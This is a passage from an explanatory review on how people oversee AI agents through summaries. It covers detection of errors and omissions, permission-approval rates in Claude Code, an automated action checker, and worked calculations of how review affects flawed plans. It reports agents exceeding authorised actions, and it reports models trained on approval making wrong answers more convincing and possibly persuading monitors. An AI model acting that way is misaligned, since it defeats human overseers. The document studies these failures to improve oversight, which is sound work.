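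Summaries can contain errors of the second type. If the clinic's summary said that the new tablet "lowered" readings by 6 points, a link would take the manager to a passage with the same figure, and the manager might miss that the record doesn't give a cause.

Readers also have to use the links. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a 2025 pilot with only six people, who opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others.

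### Do the aids people like help them find errors?

Studies of coloured text have mostly measured readers' opinions. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's film roles, along with the Wikipedia text it was supposed to reflect. About half of the answer was wrong. Participants saw it first as plain text and then in several designs that marked words or phrases by factuality score, from red for disagreement with the source to green for agreement.

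Participants' favourite design was the one that coloured every phrase. They said it made the answer easier to check than plain text did, and they trusted the model more. Their trust also rose when a design highlighted the relevant parts of the source, or numbered the source's sentences and cited those numbers in the answer.

These results don't show that participants found more errors, because the researchers didn't ask them to look for any. Participants also saw the same answer repeatedly, so they had more chance to learn its errors before they rated the later designs. The researchers had written the answer and assigned the scores by hand. A real scoring system would sometimes colour a false phrase green, and readers might then check it less carefully than if it were uncoloured.

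The rise in trust is hard to interpret. The answer was still half wrong, so readers would be wrong to trust it more. But it may be reasonable to trust a system more when it points out its own errors.

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) found the same preference in a second experiment with a different scenario. Its 208 participants appear to include the original 104. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer) compared highlighting doubtful content with hiding it, again to see how each affected trust. Hiding a doubtful statement would remove an error if the statement was false, but could create an omission if it was true.

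*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence labels and source icons in a much larger experiment. In June 2025, 5,151 American adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The wrong medical answer gave the starting dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, as 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots included source icons, and some expressed high or low confidence, whether or not the answer was right.

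Among people who saw an expression of confidence, right answers received an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5, and wrong ones 3.62. Answers with high confidence also averaged 3.77, and those with low confidence 3.62. The confidence expressed was unrelated to whether an answer was right, but it affected ratings about as much as correctness did. The researchers found no sign that it affected right and wrong answers differently.

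Labels that matched the truth should do better, because they would lower ratings of wrong answers in particular. But an effect of 0.15 points would leave most readers' opinions of a wrong dose almost unchanged. Source icons didn't significantly change accuracy ratings compared with no icons, and participants judged a screenshot, so they couldn't open the sources.

People may also misread what a confidence label means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users of AI, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others took it as the share of the answer that was right. One participant assumed that a very confident system had already verified its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which marking only the doubtful parts reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

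### Aids for finding omissions

Links and colours are attached to words in the summary, so they can't mark a fact that the summary leaves out. If someone corrected the dose in the clinic's summary and deleted the remark about patients' preferences, every phrase would be green and link to a matching line in the record. The summary would still not mention the eleven patients who fainted. A manager who took the green text as a sign that the summary was complete would be worse off than one who had no colours.

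Retrieved passages have the same weakness, because the search starts from a claim already in the summary. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who worked from retrieved passages were faster than people who searched the full text, but missed more of the key information.

Links can also run from the source to the summary. In *Traceable Text*, readers can hold down a key to highlight every part of the source that the summary covers. In the clinic's four-sentence record, the sentence about fainting would stand out because it was unhighlighted. But a good summary of a 40-page record leaves out most of it, so nearly every page would be unhighlighted. The manager would have to read those pages to check whether anything important was missing. Flags like those Bedi and colleagues tested can narrow the search to sentences that a model rates as important.

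A list of facts that the summary should contain makes omissions easier to notice. For a report on a new drug, the list might be the number of patients, the dose, the benefit, the side effects and the next decision. The manager looks for each item in the summary, finds nothing about side effects, and asks why. This requires answering five yes-or-no questions rather than trying to think of what might be missing. Each answer takes seconds because the manager is searching three sentences, not 40 pages.

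A general list like this shows that the summary doesn't mention side effects, but not whether there were any. To show that, the list has to be based on the record and include an item such as "eleven patients fainted in the first week". Someone then has to read the record to write the list. A model could write it, but might leave out the same fact the summary did. The list also has to be selective, because even an accurate summary would fail most of the checks on a list of everything in the record.

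Fox and colleagues found that lists of facts helped language models detect omissions in clinical notes, but they did not test the method with human readers. People might be better than models at deciding which missing facts matter. They might also tire of a long list and start ticking items without looking for them in the note.

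## Can someone who sees only a summary safely approve an AI's plan?

Suppose the clinic decides in September to switch its remaining patients, and asks an AI agent to arrange it. An agent is a system that carries out tasks itself, for instance by editing records and sending messages. The agent first writes a 30-step plan, and the manager receives this summary:

> Over two weeks, the agent will move the clinic's remaining patients to the new tablet at a starting dose of 5 mg, cancel their old prescriptions and write to each patient.

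All of this is accurate. But under the plan, the agent cancels every old prescription on the first day and issues the new ones gradually, so some patients will have no blood-pressure tablets for days. The manager has to approve or reject the plan without knowing this.

The closest experiments gave people the plan itself, which should have made flaws easier to find.

### People who read the whole plan

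In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied how well people supervise an agent that plans before it acts. They recruited 248 participants through Prolific, and each did six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by 2025. The agent acted in a simulation, so no real money moved, but participants earned a 5p bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

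Some participants had to accept both the plan and the agent's actions. Others could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan, correct each action as the agent proposed it, or do both. The researchers asked everyone whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers also rated the plans from 1 to 5 and counted three of the six original plans as flawed.

The table's distrust figures are calculated from the published averages for the 127 people who could not edit the plans. The ratings after editing are averages for the two groups who could edit the plans.

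| Task | Flaw in the plan | People who distrusted it | Quality before edits | Quality after edits | Correct results with no human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 16% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | No step to find the full card number | 16% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | A final step that matched none of the agent's tools | 6% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% |
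| Set alarms | None | 5% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% |
| Book flights | None | 14% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 19% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% |

These participants distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones, so by the researchers' ratings, they could not tell the two apart (d′ = 0).

The plan ratings are a debatable standard for judging participants' trust, because participants were asked whether the outcome would be correct. The credit card plan was rated flawed, but the agent usually got the right result, so trusting the plan was reasonable. The Japan trip plan was rated sound, but the agent nearly always chose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out, so the people who distrusted that plan were right about the outcome.

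The currency task is a cleaner test because the original plan always failed. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but this agent could take only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Even so, 84% of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it. The plan would have looked complete to anyone who didn't have the one-action rule in mind.

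Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate, and it slightly lowered the plans' average quality, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Edits improved the currency plan but made all three sound plans worse. A false alarm can therefore damage a good plan, as well as delay it, if the reviewer can change it. According to He and colleagues, the plans may have misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of the request. One participant mostly left them alone because "they looked fine".

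In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked thirty participants whether they would accept plans that they could check line by line. Each plan was for a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers had to move balls between rooms. Some plans were written by GPT-4o, and half of those were wrong. The others came from a conventional planning program that was always right.

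Participants judged 76% of GPT-4o's plans correctly. In another condition, they chose a line of the plan and GPT-4o rewrote everything from that point on. Their accuracy was 69% with the rewriting, and their average trust in the planner was 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study suggests only that revision could raise trust without improving judgement. This matters because the revision came from the same model and was not necessarily better. A manager who sends a plan back for revision may be reassured just by having intervened.

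Explanations raised accuracy to 88%, but each one included a verdict on whether the plan was right, which participants read before giving their own. The improvement therefore shows that people usually accepted a correct verdict, not that the explanations helped them judge the plans themselves.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review AI plans for five writing tasks, along with the source text and a draft based on each plan. Three of the plans contained a planted error: an unsuitable step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to choose a step and identify what the AI had assumed, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third had to do both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

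Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so their preferences were again a poor guide to what helps them. Each type of error appeared in a different task, so the experiment can't show whether missing steps are the hardest to notice.

The participants in all three experiments saw the plans themselves, but the clinic's manager sees only a summary. That makes even the question about assumptions harder to use, because the manager can't examine a step that the summary leaves out.

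### How often people approve agents' requests

Some of the best data on approval in practice comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

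Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate for them doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject plans more often, turning down 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval, which is evidence that they don't approve everything automatically. But they may reject a sound plan because they want something else, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many flawed plans they catch.

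Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but people who approve requests quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests.

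The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated checker that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, these commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and a flaw in a plan is often harder to spot.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When participants had to approve an agent's actions as it worked, they approved 96 (40.3%) of 238 actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. They refused about 60%, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The two experiments used different requests and settings, so neither provides a general catch rate for permission requests.

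Sometimes an approval request doesn't contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code, and the user sees only the command, much as a manager might see only a summary of a plan.

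*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than learned trust in the agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more autonomy.

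### From document summaries to plan summaries

Errors in summaries of plans are hard to catch for many of the same reasons as errors in summaries of documents. If the clinic's summary falsely said that the agent would "confirm stock with the pharmacy", the step would seem ordinary. The manager may also be in a hurry, since people use agents to save time, and may stop expecting errors if they are rare.

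Omissions could be an even bigger problem, because a flaw in a plan may lie in the relationship between steps. The clinic does need to cancel old prescriptions and issue new ones, so a summary that mentions both seems complete. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes a similar error by a real agent, which read the reviews already in a spreadsheet but updated it without using them to work out which reviews were new. The error was hard to detect from the finished spreadsheet, but a view of the agent's workflow showed the missing connection.

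Readers can also miss a mistake in one part of an approach that seems sensible overall. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers from a web-browsing agent that used GPT-4o. When a flowchart summarised the agent's steps, participants recognised only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong, although they could also open the full record of its actions. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable.

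Letting the agent summarize its own plan raises a further concern. In their experiment, Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. Anthropic hides the agent's prose from its automated checker, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, to keep the agent from talking the checker into a bad decision. By contrast, a manager who sees only a summary reads the agent's prose and none of its proposed actions.

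The manager can learn what happened from a faithful summary of the clinic's record, but a faithful summary of a plan doesn't guarantee a good result, because the plan may be bad or the agent may carry it out badly after approval. In the study by He and colleagues, 235 of 717 high-quality plans ended in the wrong result. The system may not even take the approved action, according to research cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026).

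The reviewer may also lack the relevant expertise. Physicians corrected only about a third of the planted errors in replies about medicine, their own field. The clinic's manager may understand blood-pressure treatment but not know that the prescription software applies a cancellation immediately. The manager might then miss the problem even after reading the full plan.

However, the manager knows what the clinic asked for. If the summary described switching every patient when the clinic had asked to exclude those over 75, the manager could catch the mistake without seeing the plan. Knowing the request helps less when the agent has understood the goal but chosen a harmful way to reach it.

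The manager can also ask questions. This partly overcomes the logical limit on detecting omissions, because two plans with identical summaries can produce different answers. Asking "When will the old prescriptions end?" would reveal the gap in treatment if the agent answered accurately. But the manager has to think of that question, and an inaccurate answer could be as convincing as an inaccurate summary.

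The agent could raise some questions itself. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which an agent that finds an unresolved choice with important consequences must ask the user before doing any work that depends on it. This would help if the clinic's plan left the timing of the cancellations open, but the plan already specifies the first day, so it probably wouldn't help here.

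### What approval changes in a worked example

In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 plans, 20 of them flawed. A reviewer who sees only the summaries wrongly holds back 5% of the 980 sound plans, or 49, and approves the other 931.

Suppose 20 of the plans a reviewer sees in summary are flawed. If the summaries contain signs of the flaws and the reviewer detects 30% of them, close to the physicians' rate, the reviewer holds 6 of the flawed plans and approves 14. If each flaw is instead an omission that leaves no trace in the summary, the reviewer can't tell flawed plans from sound ones. A reviewer who holds 5% of sound plans then also holds 5% of flawed ones, which is 1 of the 20.

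| | No review | Flaws leave signs in the summary | Omissions leave no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans held | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Sound plans held | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Flawed plans approved | 20 | 14 | 19 |
| Sound plans approved | 980 | 931 | 931 |
| Flawed share of approved plans | 2.0% | about 1.5% | 2.0% |

The general rule is easiest to write in terms of odds, meaning the number of flawed plans divided by the number of sound ones:

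odds after approval = odds before approval × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

If a reviewer detects 30% of flawed plans and wrongly holds 5% of sound ones, approval multiplies the odds that a plan is flawed by about 0.74. If the two rates are equal, the odds don't change, so an approved plan is no safer than an unreviewed one. To halve the odds while still holding 5% of sound plans, the reviewer would have to detect about 53% of flawed ones. Neither the physicians tested by Biro and colleagues nor OpenAI's unaided labelers, who had the source, caught that large a share of planted errors.

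When the flaws leave signs, 6 of the 55 plans the reviewer holds are flawed, so it makes sense to read those plans in full. When the omissions leave no trace, only 1 of the 50 held plans is flawed, which is no better than picking 50 plans at random.

A second reviewer who sees the same summaries can't fix this, because that person lacks the same information. If the second reviewer independently holds back 5% of the plans the first approved, about 18 flawed plans and 884 sound ones remain, and the flawed share is still 2%. With ten such reviewers in a row, about 12 flawed plans would get through, but the reviewers would also have held back nearly 400 sound plans, and 2% of the approved plans would still be flawed.

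A second reviewer can help if the flaws leave signs in the summary. If that reviewer also catches 30% of the remaining flaws, the flawed share would fall to about 1.1%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, since both reviewers are likely to miss the most plausible errors.

If a summary omits a flaw without a trace, the second reviewer needs different information from the first to catch it. Suppose the second reviewer reads the approved plans in full, detects 60% of the flaws and wrongly holds 5% of the sound plans. The flawed share would fall to about 0.9%. The 60% is an assumption, and participants in the study by He and colleagues did far worse with full plans. The reviewer therefore also needs the time and expertise to use them.

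### Can other safeguards make a summary sufficient?

Summaries might still be safe to use if the manager only sorts plans by risk from them and reads the risky ones in full. This would work for the clinic's plan. The manager can see from the summary that the agent will change every remaining patient's prescriptions, which is reason enough to read the full plan even though the summary hides the flaw.

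Sorting plans by their summaries fails if a summary leaves out what makes the plan risky. A plan to "tidy the patient database" might include permanently deleting records that look like duplicates. A safer system would sort plans by their actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one that blocks dangerous actions, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The system classifies actions by whether people can undo them and how much damage they could do. A classification error can still let a dangerous action through. When Anthropic tested its automated checker on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the checker missed 17%.

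Having people write their own permission policies for an AI agent doesn't necessarily help. In the initial sample of 94 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, those who wrote policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions as they came up.

As another safeguard, the clinic could require every summary to include headings for irreversible steps, the people affected, and the plan's assumptions. The manager would notice a blank entry, as with the line for side effects in the clinic's reports, but couldn't tell from the summary alone whether "Interruptions to treatment: none" was true.

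The evidence on such headings is mixed. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues replaced the flowchart with a list of requirements and assumptions, participants recognized 65% of wrong answers as wrong, up from 39%. The two formats used different questions, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers then built a new interface around the list and tested it with another 12 participants. People found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A manager who sees every heading filled in could likewise assume that the plan has been checked.

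The clinic could also have someone read a random sample of the full plans. If 2% of plans are flawed, a sample of 50 from the 1,000 would contain only one flawed plan on average, so this would do little to stop flawed plans directly. It would mainly show how often the summaries hide problems, and that takes a fairly large sample. There is a 36% chance that a sample of 50 contains no flawed plans. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the clinic would need to sample about 149 plans, or about 299 if the reader misses half the flaws even in the full plan.

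The clinic can check its reviewers too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends assessing the quality of a sample of their reviews and giving them test proposals that contain a serious mistake, with the system blocking those proposals before they take effect. These tests would expose a manager who approves everything. But if the test summaries contain signs of the mistake, a good score is little evidence that a manager would catch omissions that leave no signs.

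Making the steps reversible is more promising, because it can limit the harm from flaws that nobody notices in advance. Suppose each flawed plan would harm 100 patients if the agent completed it. Without review, the 20 flawed plans would harm 2,000 patients. Approval from summaries would reduce this to 1,400 if the flaws left signs, but only to 1,900 if they didn't. If the agent also had to pause after the first ten patients, and staff noticed the problem then 80% of the time, the 19 flawed plans that got through would harm 532 patients.

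These numbers are invented, and the benefit depends on staff noticing the harm and being able to stop it. A new prescription can replace a cancelled one, but it can't undo a stroke the patient had in between. Some actions, such as sending confidential records to the wrong person, are irreversible as soon as they happen. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or an additional confirmation for these requests. A confirmation based on the same summary would omit the same information, so the reviewer should see the action itself. Anthropic argues that its automated checker is safer than typical manual approval, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

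The manager also can't rely on the summary to show that a plan is gradual. "Over two weeks" suggests that the clinic could stop after the first few patients, but the agent cancels everyone's old prescription on the first day. If the prescription software let the agent change or cancel only ten patients' prescriptions a day, that limit would apply even if the summary left out the timing.
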